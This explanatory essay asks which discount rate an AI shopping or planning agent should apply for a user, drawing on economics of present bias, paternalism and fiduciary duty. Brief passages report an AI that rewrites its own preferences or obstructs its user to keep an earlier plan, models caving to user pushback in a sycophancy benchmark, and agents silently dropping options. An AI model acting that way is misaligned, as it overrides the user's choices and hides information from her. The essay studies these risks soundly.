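# Which discount rate an AI agent should use when it acts for someone

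## What a discount rate is, and where an agent has to choose one

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which the present value of money or consumption falls the later it arrives. Governments apply one when they decide whether a sea wall is worth its cost, firms apply one to investments, and anyone who saves, borrows or puts off a repair behaves as if they had one. An AI agent that buys, saves or plans for someone also needs one. Economists use "principal" for the person or body that an agent acts for. When the principal is an individual using an AI agent, "user" is the plainer word.

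Suppose a user's refrigerator breaks and she tells her agent to order a new one. One model costs $600, and another costs $900 but uses $50 less electricity a year. Both last ten years, so the more expensive model costs an extra $300 now and saves $500 over its life. Whether it is the better buy depends on how much a dollar saved in year eight is worth compared with a dollar spent today, which she has not told the agent. The savings are worth the extra $300 if the agent uses a discount rate below about 10.6% a year. At 3%, they are worth about $427 today, so it should buy the more expensive model. At 20%, they are worth about $210, so it should buy the cheaper one.

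### Why instructions run out

More instructions would not necessarily settle which discount rate to use. "Buy the cheapest" could mean the $600 model, which is cheapest at the checkout, or the $900 model, which is cheapest over ten years. The controls that companies now build into shopping agents also leave open whether to minimize the purchase price or the long-term cost. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay for what they pick, on 13 November 2026, according to MediaNews's *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026). The user approves each purchase for now, but OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits, product categories and time windows within which an agent can act more freely. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026).

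None of these settings puts a price on waiting. A cap can even tilt the choice, since it covers the purchase price and leaves out the electricity bill: a user who sets hers at $700 has picked the inefficient refrigerator, probably without meaning to. Her approval at the checkout does not remove the problem either, because by then the agent has already decided which refrigerators to show her. (The volumes are still small. Financial Express, in *What is ChatGPT Wallet*, notes that DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from AI agents.)

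Buchanan and Foster (2026) argue in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a user cannot write down a rule for every case, because she cannot foresee all the decisions she delegates, and that the model applies its own default to whatever she leaves open. They measured this for risk by having twelve models choose among portfolios with different returns and volatility. All twelve were risk averse, but to different degrees, so the same menu implied different portfolios depending on which model the user asked. Their experiment did not measure patience, but the argument still applies, since the agent has to order one refrigerator or the other, and either order fits only some discount rates.

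A single rate from the user would not be enough either, because people do not seem to apply the same rate to every choice. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of several decades of research, describes an experiment in which Richard Thaler asked people how much they would want in a year in place of a sum now. On average, they wanted four times as much to wait for $15, but only a third more to wait for $3,000. An agent that learned its user's rate from small purchases would therefore discount her pension far too heavily.

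### Three ways to discount

The present value of a later sum is the amount today that the chooser treats as equally good. It equals the later sum multiplied by the discount factor. At 3% a year, the factor is 1/1.03, or about 0.971, for one year and about 0.744 for ten years. The $50 that the efficient refrigerator saves in its tenth year is therefore worth about $37 today. Adding up the present values of all ten years' savings gives the $427 above.

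The size of the discount rate is separate from the way the discount factor shrinks with delay. Under exponential discounting, the factor is 1/(1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate and t is the delay in years, so it falls by the same proportion each year. At 3%, $100 due in ten years is worth $74.41 today, and $100 due in twenty years is worth $55.37, because each decade multiplies the value by about 0.744. Paul Samuelson introduced this form in a 1937 article and, according to Frederick and colleagues, claimed neither that people behave this way nor that they should. It still caught on, partly because it is simple and resembles compound interest.

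In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz gave exponential discounting a better defence. He showed that someone who keeps re-evaluating a plan will reliably stick to it only if she discounts at a constant rate, which can be zero. Any other curve can produce time inconsistency, which means she prefers one plan in advance and another when the moment comes, despite learning nothing new. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* credits this result with turning a modelling convenience into a standard of rationality.

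In measured behaviour, the yearly discount rate falls as the delay grows. When Thaler asked what sum would be as good as $15 now, the median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. Frederick and colleagues calculate that these answers imply yearly rates of 345%, 120% and 19% with continuous compounding. Hyperbolic discounting fits this pattern because it is steep over short delays and flatter over long ones. Its usual form is 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and k sets the steepness. If k = 0.013 and t is in days, $100 due in 30 days is worth 100/1.39, or about $72, and $100 due in a year is worth about $17.

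A person with that curve would take $100 now over $130 in 30 days, because the $130 is worth only $93.53 to her. If both payments are pushed back by 180 days, she prefers to wait, because the $100 is then worth $29.94 to her and the $130 is worth $34.85. Experimenters have found such reversals in people and pigeons. But she can hold both preferences today without having changed her mind. She is inconsistent only if she takes the $100 after all when the 180 days are up, and *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting* points out that few experiments call their subjects back to check.

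Economists often model the reversal with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which has simpler algebra. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, multiplies the value of an immediate outcome by 1, and the values of outcomes one, two and three periods ahead by βδ, βδ² and βδ³, and so on. Here δ is an ordinary exponential factor and β is present bias, an extra penalty on everything that is not immediate; β = 1 means no such penalty. In one of his illustrations β is 0.6 and δ is 0.99. Then $100 is worth $59.40 if it comes next period and $58.81 if it comes the period after, so nearly all the loss happens in the first period. A person with this discounting who is choosing between $100 in five periods and $110 in six plans to wait for the $110, since the extra period reduces the value by only 1%. When the fifth period comes, the $110 is worth $65.34 to her, so she takes the $100.

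Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed this curve in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about later ones. Laibson then applied it to conflicts within a single person.

### Reasons to discount that are not about time

A person can turn down later money for reasons that have little to do with impatience. Frederick and colleagues therefore use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, and "time preference" only for preferring to have utility sooner. Pure time preference, written ρ, is the part of the discount rate that gives later wellbeing less weight only because it is later.

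ρ might be only a small part of a measured rate. A user who prefers $100 today to $110 in a year appears to discount at 10% or more. But if she sees a 5% chance that the later payment never arrives and expects prices to rise by 3%, the $110 has an expected purchasing power of about $101.46 in today's money, so those two expectations account for most of the 10%. If she also expects a raise, an extra dollar will matter less to her next year than it does now, which may well explain the rest. Even if her ρ is zero, she should take $100 today over $102 in a year if her bank pays 4% interest, because she can turn the $100 into $104.

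Researchers struggle to separate these reasons from pure time preference. Frederick and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people's answers implied yearly discount rates of 9% to 60%. The participants had lived through three-digit inflation, and they had to imagine that the institute owing them money was temporarily short of funds. Frederick and colleagues conclude that such reasons might explain the answers entirely, without any pure time preference. Estimates from real refrigerator purchases imply rates between 45% and 300%, depending on the assumed cost of electricity, but buyers may not know the running costs or may not believe the label.

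An agent counts the same risk twice if it multiplies a warranty's value by the chance that the seller survives, then discounts at a rate that includes the user's worry about sellers going bust. If it copies a rate that buyers formed without knowing electricity prices, its decision will reflect their ignorance, even though it could look the prices up.

Hardly anyone objects to discounting a benefit because it is uncertain, but pure time preference is more controversial. Frank Ramsey, who helped found the theory, called discounting later utility "ethically indefensible" in 1928. Philosophers who agree with him about a single life hold a view called temporal neutrality, which says that the timing of a good or a harm does not matter in itself. They can still discount for uncertainty, mortality or the growth of capital.

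### A million dollars in a hundred years

The choice of rate changes the answer by a couple of hundred dollars over a refrigerator's lifetime, but over a century it largely determines the answer. The table shows today's value of $1 million due in 100 years, in inflation-adjusted dollars.

| Discounting | Discount factor | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% a year | 0.249 | about $249,000 |
| 3% a year | 0.0520 | about $52,000 |
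| 5.5% a year | 0.00473 | about $4,700 |
| 1/(1 + kt), k = 0.013 per day | 0.00210 | about $2,100 |

The 1.4% and 5.5% rates come from the dispute between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over climate policy. The distant million is worth about 53 times as much today at 1.4% as at 5.5%.

At 100 years the hyperbolic row has the lowest value in the table, but by then its discount rate is only about 1% a year and still falling. Although the rate drops below 5.5% after about 18 years, the early discounting is so heavy that the hyperbolic value doesn't pass the 5.5% value until about year 118. At 200 years, $1 million is worth about $1,050 under hyperbolic discounting and $22 at 5.5%. The hyperbolic value passes even the 3% value after about 238 years. So if the formula is taken literally, a person who seems very impatient about next month can put more weight on the twenty-third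 century than a government that discounts at 5.5%.

The hyperbolic row illustrates what a formula does far outside its data, and one should not take it literally. Its value of k is the one that Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) give for human controls in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. That value belongs to a tradition of experiments with short delays and small sums. For example, Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999), in *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, offered at most $85 after at most six months. There is also some evidence against the flat tail. When Frederick and colleagues plotted the results of many studies against their time horizons, they found that the decline in rates came from the short delays, with no further fall among studies with horizons beyond one year.

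### Whose later costs

If an agent discounts a refrigerator's running costs too steeply, the user who chose it loses money, but she can complain or change the settings. The $1 million could instead be a cost to other people. Suppose a user who owns a workshop asks her agent to buy a tank for waste solvent. The cheap tank will leak in a hundred years and cost the neighbours $1 million to clean up, while a tank that never leaks costs $20,000 more. By the time of the leak the user will be dead, and the people who will drink from the neighbours' well have not been born, so they cannot complain about the choice. At a 3% discount rate, avoiding the leak is worth $52,000 today, so the agent should buy the better tank. At 5.5%, it should buy the cheap one.

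An agent therefore has to decide separately how to weigh later effects on the user and later effects on other people. The user's impatience may be a good reason to let her have the cheaper refrigerator, but it is much harder to see why it should lead the agent to give less weight to a harm to her neighbours. Several of the ordinary reasons for discounting also apply differently to other people. For example, the chance that she will not live to enjoy a benefit does not affect whether someone else will be there to suffer a loss.

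Derek Parfit's work blurs this border. He argued that a person's hopes, plans and attachments only partly survive into her further future, so her later self is somewhat like another person, and that it cannot be irrational to care less about that self. Frederick and colleagues call this the most compelling argument for positive time preference. Frederick found no link between people's discount rates and how similar they felt to themselves five years before or after, but this result bears on why people discount and doesn't test Parfit's claim about rationality. Parfit's argument can also count against discounting, because if the user at seventy is partly someone else, leaving her with burdens starts to look like harming another person.

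An agent without instructions has several candidate rates to choose from. It could use the revealed rate, which it infers from its user's choices. It could use the considered rate, the one she would endorse on reflection, with present bias removed. It could use the market rate, since she can save or borrow at that rate however patient she is. It could use a social discount rate, which weighs costs and benefits to society over time, often across generations, and choose its ρ on ethical grounds. Or it could keep two rates, using her own to choose her refrigerator and a different one for decisions that affect the neighbours' well.

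## Following the rate that the user's choices reveal

An agent that follows its user's choices infers her discount rate from what she buys, saves and puts off, and then applies that rate when it acts for her. For most purchases, nobody would suggest that an agent do anything but follow her preferences. If she likes strong coffee, it orders strong coffee without asking whether she ought to like it. In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz found it hard to see why anyone should disregard what people's choices reveal about time, when economists broadly accept what those choices reveal about goods. *The Social Discount Rate* (Caplin and Leahy, 2000) quotes the passage as an expression of how most economists feel, though Caplin and Leahy themselves disagree with it.

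Following the user's revealed rate rests on consumer sovereignty, the principle that each person is the judge of what is good for her, so whoever acts for her should go by her choices. The principle arguably fits an agent better than a government. A government must choose one rate for millions of people who disagree, whereas the agent has one user, who spends her own money and lives with the result. She also took the agent on to do her shopping. If she would rather go to Lisbon this year and replace the boiler next year, the agent has no obvious standing to object.

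### The risk in correcting her

Behavioural paternalists want governments to use what psychologists know about people's errors to steer them towards choices that are better by their own standards. Typical proposals are taxes on fatty food and automatic enrolment in savings plans. Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, grant for the sake of argument that people make these errors, but deny that policymakers know enough to correct them. They adapt Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner could gather the scattered knowledge an economy depends on. To correct someone's impatience, an outsider would have to know what she truly prefers, how large her bias is, what she already does to counter it, how it interacts with her other biases, and whether outside help would undermine her own efforts. A policymaker would also have to know how all this varies across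 the population.

An agent with one user can mostly ignore variation across the population, and with her bank records it may estimate the size of her bias better than a legislature could. But correcting the bias is still hard. Suppose she knows that she overspends, so she has half her salary sent to an account she cannot touch and spends the other half freely. An agent that sees only her card payments will conclude that she is impatient and save even more, correcting a fault she has already dealt with. Or suppose she keeps putting off joining a gym but is also too optimistic about how often she would use it. If the agent gets her to join without correcting her optimism, she will pay for a membership she doesn't use.

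Rizzo and Whitman expect paternalists who lack this knowledge to fall back on their own preferences. For an AI agent, that would presumably mean the default from its training, and the twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested had different defaults for risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has since argued that behavioural policy can overcome the knowledge problem, or plausibly could. Rizzo and Whitman dispute this in *The Unsolved Hayekian Knowledge Problem in Behavioral Economics*. An agent that has watched one person's spending for years is probably the best case for Sunstein's side. But the argument from her authority would still hold even if the agent knew everything about her, because knowing that she will regret the trip to Lisbon does not give the agent the right to cancel her flight.

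### January and March

"Copy the user" is a single policy only if she is consistent over time. Suppose that her present bias, β, is 0.7 and that she does not discount in any other way. A $600 transfer in March would pay for physiotherapy, and the relief to her back in April would be worth $800 to her. In January both amounts lie in the future, so she multiplies both by 0.7, and the plan is worth 0.7 × (800 − 600) = +$140. She tells the agent to make the transfer. In March the $600 is immediate and only the relief is still to come, so the same plan is worth 0.7 × 800 − 600 = −$40, and she tells the agent to cancel. She has learned nothing new about her back or the price. (With a β above 0.75 she would go ahead in both months, so it matters a good deal how present-biased people really are.)

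Each instruction implies a different discount rate. In January she would give up $600 in March for anything over $600 in April, which is a rate of zero. In March she would want at least $857 in April to give up the $600, which is a rate of 43% a month, or more than 7,000% a year when compounded. An agent that applied the March rate to her pension would save almost nothing, even though she does not discount at all between two months that are both some way off.

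The agent has to decide which of the two judgements to carry out. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, wrote that consumer sovereignty "has no meaning" here, because a person over time is in effect many people. He compared such a person to a family of brothers who live off an estate. The oldest brother divides the income, but each year the oldest dies and the next one takes over, with favourites of his own. Telling an outsider to respect the family's wishes does not help, since those wishes change with the head of the family.

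Strotz nevertheless offered some practical advice, which favours her January choice. He thought a person can probably divide her resources among future dates as well as anyone could do it for her, provided none of those dates is close. He worried about decisions in which she gets something now and gives something up later. On this view, the agent still follows a revealed rate, but takes it only from choices she makes well ahead. It would therefore make the transfer. It would also do so if it set β to 1, as some economists propose. Strotz did not claim to have solved the ethical problem, which he suspected might be unanswerable.

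Caplin and Leahy would also count the user's preferences in April. By then she has paid the $600 and received the $800 benefit, so even if she counts the past cost in full, she is $200 better off. They argue that people usually discount the past too, which would make her even gladder that she paid. They call it a "dictatorship of the present" when only the current self's preferences count. Their objection applies even without present bias, because someone who discounts at a constant rate and keeps to every plan can still wish later that she had saved more.

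There is also a case for following her March judgement, since March is when she has to find the money. It was easy to be patient in January, when she did not yet have to give anything up. Her reversal does not show which judgement is mistaken, because making her as impatient in January as she is in March would make her just as consistent as holding her to January's patience. In *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, a reply to critics of their book on the subject, Rizzo and Whitman describe such reversals as part of a negotiation between a desire to indulge and a desire to wait, and she need not have settled it in advance. She may also be learning, since people sometimes find out only on the day that a plan is harder to carry out than they had thought. Rizzo and Whitman concede that someone who repeatedly makes and breaks the same plan might be failing to learn. This concession matters more for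 an agent than for a government, because the agent has a record of every transfer she scheduled and then cancelled.

### Three ways to carry out her preferences

Suppose the clinic also charges a nonrefundable $50 booking fee in January. The simplest way for the agent to act on her preferences is to replan at every step, doing whatever is best by her weights on that day. In January the booking is worth 140 − 50 = $90, so the agent pays the fee, and in March it cancels. She has lost $50 for nothing, which is worse than never having booked by her weights in any month. Strotz called a person who plans like this a "spendthrift", and economists now call her naive, because she doesn't foresee her own change of mind.

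Replanning can lose an agent far more than a booking fee. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent that can collect one reward at a time of its choosing. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent gives full weight to rewards at the current step and the next, and none to later ones. At the first step it waits, planning to take the 2/3. At the second step it now counts the 3/4 as well, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and collects nothing. An agent that discounted rewards by 10% for each step of delay would take the 3/4 at the third step. Lattimore and Hutter add that such failures seem rare among game-playing programs that look only a fixed number of moves ahead, presumably because few games reward waiting like this.

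A sophisticated planner anticipates her later choices, rejects any plan that she will not follow through, and picks the best of the rest. Strotz called this consistent planning. An agent that plans this way foresees the cancellation in March and does not pay the booking fee. It might instead buy a $200 exercise course in January that brings $300 worth of relief later, because the course's net value in January is 0.7 × $300 − $200 = $10. This is much less than the $90 expected from the physiotherapy, but the user will actually get it.

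Lattimore and Hutter model this kind of planning as a game in which the agent at each step is a separate player with its own weights. In one of their examples, the first player can immediately take a reward that it values at 8, or let the second player choose between an outcome that the first player values at 9 and one that it values at 5. Under its own weights, the second player prefers the outcome that the first values at 5. The first player can predict this, so it takes the 8.

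Under their assumptions, such a game always has at least one equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would gain by departing from when its turn comes. But it can have more than one. The agent that waited forever has two, one in which it takes the 1/2 at once and another in which it takes the 2/3 a step later. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to avoid inconsistent discounting. The method also requires the agent to know exactly how its user will discount at every later date, which is hard for an agent that is still inferring her rate from her purchases.

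The agent can also bind the user to the plan she made in January. Strotz called this precommitment and practised it himself by having his university pay his salary over twelve months instead of nine, which meant forgoing interest. In January the user would pay up to $140 for a transfer that she could not cancel. Strotz was puzzled that people do not bind themselves more often, and he attributed this to uncertainty. By March her back may have recovered, or she may have lost her job. A locked savings account would stay locked in either case, but an agent could ask what has changed since January and release her if something has. However, a user who wants her $600 back will probably find a change to report.

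Some ways of discounting avoid this conflict. Lattimore and Hutter let the weights change with the agent's age and prove that its plans will hold if and only if the relative weight of any two future dates never changes. The user's weights don't meet this condition, because April counts as much as March in January but only 0.7 times as much once March arrives. Weights that depend only on the delay, as hers do, meet it only if the discount rate is constant, which is Strotz's result, while almost any pattern of weights attached to calendar dates meets it. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that the loss from inconsistency is small when the weights shift only a little in total, so a user who is only slightly present-biased would not lose much over a few choices.

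Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider a highly capable AI that itself has time-inconsistent preferences, perhaps inherited from people. They argue that it could be rational in the economists' sense and still have reason to distrust its future self, so it might rewrite its preferences. In their example, the AI divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + t. On Monday it prefers a reward of 30 on Wednesday, which it values at 10, to a reward of 16 on Tuesday, which it values at 8. On Tuesday it would take the 16, because it then values the 30 at only 15. But if on Monday it changes the divisor to 1 + t + m, where m is the number of days since the change, then on Tuesday it still values the 30 at 10 and the 16 at 8, so it waits. If it cannot rewrite its preferences, it might constrain its future self in other ways, such as by withholding information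 from it.

This is a thought experiment, and Miller and Yampolskiy tested no system, but it suggests that one way of copying a user is risky. An agent that adopted her January preferences as its own goals would have a reason to obstruct her in March, whereas an agent that treats her choices as instructions would not. Miller and Yampolskiy urge designers to give AI systems time-consistent preferences if they can. Such an agent could still serve an inconsistent user, but its designers would have to decide which of her judgements it should follow.

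### When the impulsive self does the choosing

The user gave her instructions deliberately in both January and March. An agent could also learn from much less deliberate behaviour, such as a purchase at midnight or the twentieth video in a row. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models what happens when a platform learns from such behaviour. The platform's only aim is its users' welfare, but it can observe only how long people stay, and it treats longer visits as a sign that they are happier.

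Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a long-run self. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the long-run self decides. While the long-run self is interested, it gets an average value v from each item, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of what she could be doing instead. On average, then, she is interested for 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. After that she would like to leave, but the impulsive self keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs her W. Her long-run benefit from a visit is therefore

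(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and if this is negative she does not visit at all. The average length of a visit is 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items. The table works this out for v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self (p) | Average items per visit | Long-run benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none, as she stays away | 0 |

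As the platform makes its content more compulsive, visits grow longer and the user gets less out of them, until she abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the content that keeps her longest always leaves her long-run self with no benefit. The platform could not detect this from the length of visits. If it improved its content instead, keeping p at 0 while raising q to 0.92 and v to 1.52, the average visit would be 12.5 items and her benefit would rise to 6.5. Raising p to about 0.71 would also produce visits of 12.5 items, but her benefit would fall to 2.5.

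An agent that learns its user's discount rate from her purchases could wrongly conclude that she is impatient. Suppose she buys more when it offers to spread the cost over instalments. The agent may take this as a sign of impatience and offer instalments more often, which produces more purchases that it reads the same way.

Defenders of the user's choices can reply that the model assumes part of its conclusion. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the long-run self's preferences as the person's actual ones. The impulsive self likes the extra items, but the formula gives this no weight. Someone who thinks the person's preferences in March count as much as those in January can reject that premise, and without it much of the loss disappears. This reply is less convincing for the user in the fourth row, who looks at fifteen items and later judges that she gained nothing from them.

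A better reply is that the long-run self makes choices too. She decides whether to visit, and she can delete the app or set a spending limit. An agent that copied those decisions as well as her midnight purchases would still be following her revealed preferences, but with more evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues think that platforms should also use data other than the length of visits. They do not want to treat all compulsive content as harmful, since some of it is also more valuable to the long-run self. Their model even gives Rizzo and Whitman some support, because an outsider who wanted to protect the long-run self would need to know p, which the platform cannot observe.

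An agent could also ask her which choices to follow, but her answer may depend on when it asks. In February she will tell it to go ahead with the transfer, and in March she will tell it to cancel, so the agent largely determines her answer by choosing when to ask.

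## Following the rate the user would endorse on reflection

The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin offer a way to choose between the answer a user gives in February and the one she gives in March. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), they judge a person's welfare from an imaginary earlier period in which she has nothing to decide. Every cost and benefit is then in the future, so present bias cannot change which plan looks best. This long-run criterion therefore sets β, the present-bias parameter, to 1 and keeps her other preferences, including her ordinary discount factor, δ. O'Donoghue and Rabin found this viewpoint natural because economists use present bias to describe failures of self-control.

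In the refrigerator example, a user who discounts at 3% a year and has a β of 0.7 values the $900 model's electricity savings at 0.7 × 427 = $299 when she is about to pay the extra $300, so she picks the $600 model. The long-run criterion sets β to 1, which makes the savings worth the full $427, so her agent should buy the $900 model. A second user has no present bias but discounts at 10.7% a year. She also values the savings at $299 and picks the $600 model. The long-run criterion leaves her discount rate unchanged, so her agent should order the $600 model.

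An agent that saw only this purchase could not tell which of the two users it was working for. It could ask what the user would order if payment and delivery were both a year away. Only the first user would switch to the $900 model.

The criterion does not treat impatience as a mistake, so someone who consistently prefers money at thirty to money at seventy gets a small pension. But a user who thought it over might reject her present bias and also decide that 10.7% is too high, once she sees what it does to her savings. Setting β to 1 is therefore only a first approximation to her considered rate, and some proposals for AI go further.

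### Choice engines and fiduciaries

*Brave New World?* (Sunstein 2025, first posted in July 2024) proposes "choice engines", AI systems that would help consumers choose and that the law might authorize or require. Sunstein thinks they could make people considerably better off by making up for missing information and behavioural biases. These biases produce what he calls internalities, the costs people impose on their future selves. The first refrigerator buyer loses about $127 this way, because she gives up savings worth $427 to keep $300.

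A choice engine can supply missing information by showing what each refrigerator costs to run. To correct for present bias, it also has to settle on a discount rate. Even showing only a ten-year total involves choosing a rate, because adding up the bills without discounting them means using a rate of zero. That total makes the $900 model look $200 cheaper, which would mislead the second buyer, for whom it is a dollar too expensive.

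Sunstein wants consumers to keep considerable freedom of choice even where internalities are at stake, because they care about different things. If a choice engine only recommends the $900 model, the user can still choose the other one. An agent that buys without asking removes that option, so the user's freedom would have to come from the agent's settings or from a chance to reverse the order. Sunstein also warns that choice engines might have biases, perhaps including some that people don't have, and that self-interested companies might use them to exploit consumers. For example, a company that makes expensive, efficient refrigerators would have a reason to supply an agent that always favors the buyer's future self.

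A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or an investment adviser, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the principal. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) set out steps for designing an AI system whose operator has such duties. Among other things, they ask the designer whether the system discounts future rewards, and by how much. Loyalty can mean obeying the principal's directions or serving her best interests. They choose the second meaning for AI because instructions to a complex system never cover everything it has to do.

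They suggest that a fiduciary could help by correcting a principal's inconsistent discounting, and a footnote sketches how an AI might do so. It would learn what the user values by assuming that she has a certain level of patience. It would then keep those values fixed and recommend what she should do if she were more patient. (They write patience as β, but theirs is an ordinary discount factor and has nothing to do with present bias.)

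This goes beyond the long-run criterion. The second refrigerator buyer discounts consistently at 10.7%, but an agent that advised her at 5% would value the savings at $386 and recommend the $900 model. Benthall and Shekman have investment advice in mind, where nudging a client to consider the long term is a normal part of the job. It is less obvious that someone who hires an agent to replace her refrigerator has asked for this.

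The advice would also depend on how patient the agent assumed she was to begin with. Suppose a user would be equally happy with a weekend trip now or $1,000 in a year. If the agent assumes that she values money 5% less when it comes a year later, it concludes that the trip is worth $950 to her. If it assumes 30%, it concludes $700. Suppose it then advises her using the 5% figure, which values the money at $950. Under the first assumption the two options are equally good, while under the second the money is better by $250. Her behaviour is consistent with both assumptions. Benthall and Shekman acknowledge that a discount factor fitted to someone's choices may be an artefact of the method.

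The law sometimes avoids such guesses by imposing a common standard. In many American states, trustees must follow the prudent investor rule, which defines a beneficiary's interests by modern portfolio theory. If a beneficiary wants the trust to sell certain shares for political reasons, the trustee does not necessarily have to comply. Lawmakers could set a similar standard of patience for AI agents. This would limit the guesswork, but it would treat the two refrigerator buyers alike. Benthall and Shekman note that such standards let designers ignore important differences between users.

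### What developers ask for and what training rewards

Some AI developers already tell their models what to do when a user's immediate wish conflicts with her long-term interest. Anthropic does this in its constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing and not to serve short-term impulses at its expense. When a user relies on Claude for a task, it matters whether she would, on reflection, endorse that reliance. But if she wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Anthropic wants Claude to lean towards respecting her autonomy.

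The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tell models to help users rather than flatter them, and forbid models from steering users to serve the model's own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts. An agent that followed both documents could warn a user that the $600 refrigerator will cost her more in the end, but it should not drop that refrigerator from the list without telling her. Neither document sets a discount rate or defines how long the long term is.

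Training can work against these instructions. Developers commonly have people compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce more answers like the ones those people preferred. A rating collected right after an answer puts no direct weight on anything that happens to the user later, as if the discount factor for next week were zero. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, calls this narrow focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia".

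They sort the long-term harms that such ratings can miss into four areas: thinking and learning, relationships, emotional life, and identity and agency. One example they cite is a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. They ran no experiment of their own and acknowledge that long-term effects are hard to trace to a particular behaviour of a model. Changing what developers measure may not be enough. When recommendation platforms moved from counting clicks to measuring "long-term value", they mostly measured whether users kept coming back, which addicted users also do.

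Denton and colleagues want developers to state whose welfare a model serves, over what horizon and according to which values. They do not want to replace immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of long-term welfare.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI companies offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term wellbeing. A user could choose a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her. The coach would have to explain its objections by reference to her stated goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it. The company would follow up days or weeks later to measure outcomes such as regret and progress towards her goals.

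Choosing the coach in January would be a weak precommitment, since she could switch to the concierge in March. That makes it safer than a locked savings account if her circumstances change, but less effective against present bias. Anderson and colleagues concede that an opt-in mode can still be paternalistic, because defaults and labels also steer people.

A coach is also of little use if it gives in as soon as the user argues. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test this, called GoalPref-Bench. GPT-4o wrote its 250 scenarios, each about a person whose immediate preference gets in the way of a long-term goal, such as someone who wants to avoid injury but prefers extreme workouts. One copy of Qwen3 235B gave advice, while another played the person and pushed back for ten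 rounds. After each round, GPT-4o mini judged whether the adviser had given in.

The odds that the adviser would side with the immediate preference rose by roughly 40% with each round of the argument. Giving the adviser a profile of the person's background and personality made no significant difference. But when the person argued from her own experiences and feelings, the odds that the adviser would give in were about 4.6 times as high as when she raised generic objections.

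These results come from one model talking to simulated people. The adviser's instructions also explained why an agreeable answer would be tempting, for example because it would please the user, so the test does not show how often models give in without that explanation. The scoring counts any shift towards the immediate preference as a failure, which is fair in the scenarios because the simulated person still wants the goal and is only trying to avoid the effort. But a real user who describes how hard her savings plan has become may be giving her agent a good reason to change it.

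### Whether there is a considered rate to find

These proposals seem to assume that a user who chooses inconsistently still has a rate that she would settle on if nothing distorted her choices. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden doubt this in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that behavioural economists picture a person as a consistent inner agent inside a psychological shell that distorts her choices, and then try to remove the distortions to recover what the inner agent wants. But Infante and his colleagues see no psychological evidence that removing someone's errors would leave consistent preferences.

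They imagine a person with unlimited powers of reasoning, attention and memory. Even she might want cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is there. She has not made a mistake, because she can't work out what to like by reasoning. The same may be true of waiting. A user may feel the pull of $600 in March and not in January, and better reasoning won't necessarily settle which feeling she should follow.

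In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe preferences as layered, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to general values, and the layers can conflict. They also collect evidence that hunger can change how impatient a person is, that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, and that the wording of a question can change the answer. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. An agent might therefore get one discount rate by asking a user what she wants to have at seventy and another by asking what she would give up this month.

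The agent can also change the preferences it is trying to follow. If it saves heavily on a user's behalf for ten years, she may become someone who likes saving and then approve of the rate it used. Her approval would be weak evidence that it had found her considered rate at the start. Kanwal and Tran want developers to treat this influence as part of the alignment problem, and to ask whether a user endorses on reflection the way her preferences change, and whether the change is free of manipulation.

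A defender of the considered rate can reply that the rate does not have to exist before the user reflects. When a user goes through her accounts and decides to put 10% of her salary into a pension, she makes a judgement that an agent can follow without assuming that an inner self had already made it. Her decision may depend on how the question came up, but so do most decisions that people treat as binding.

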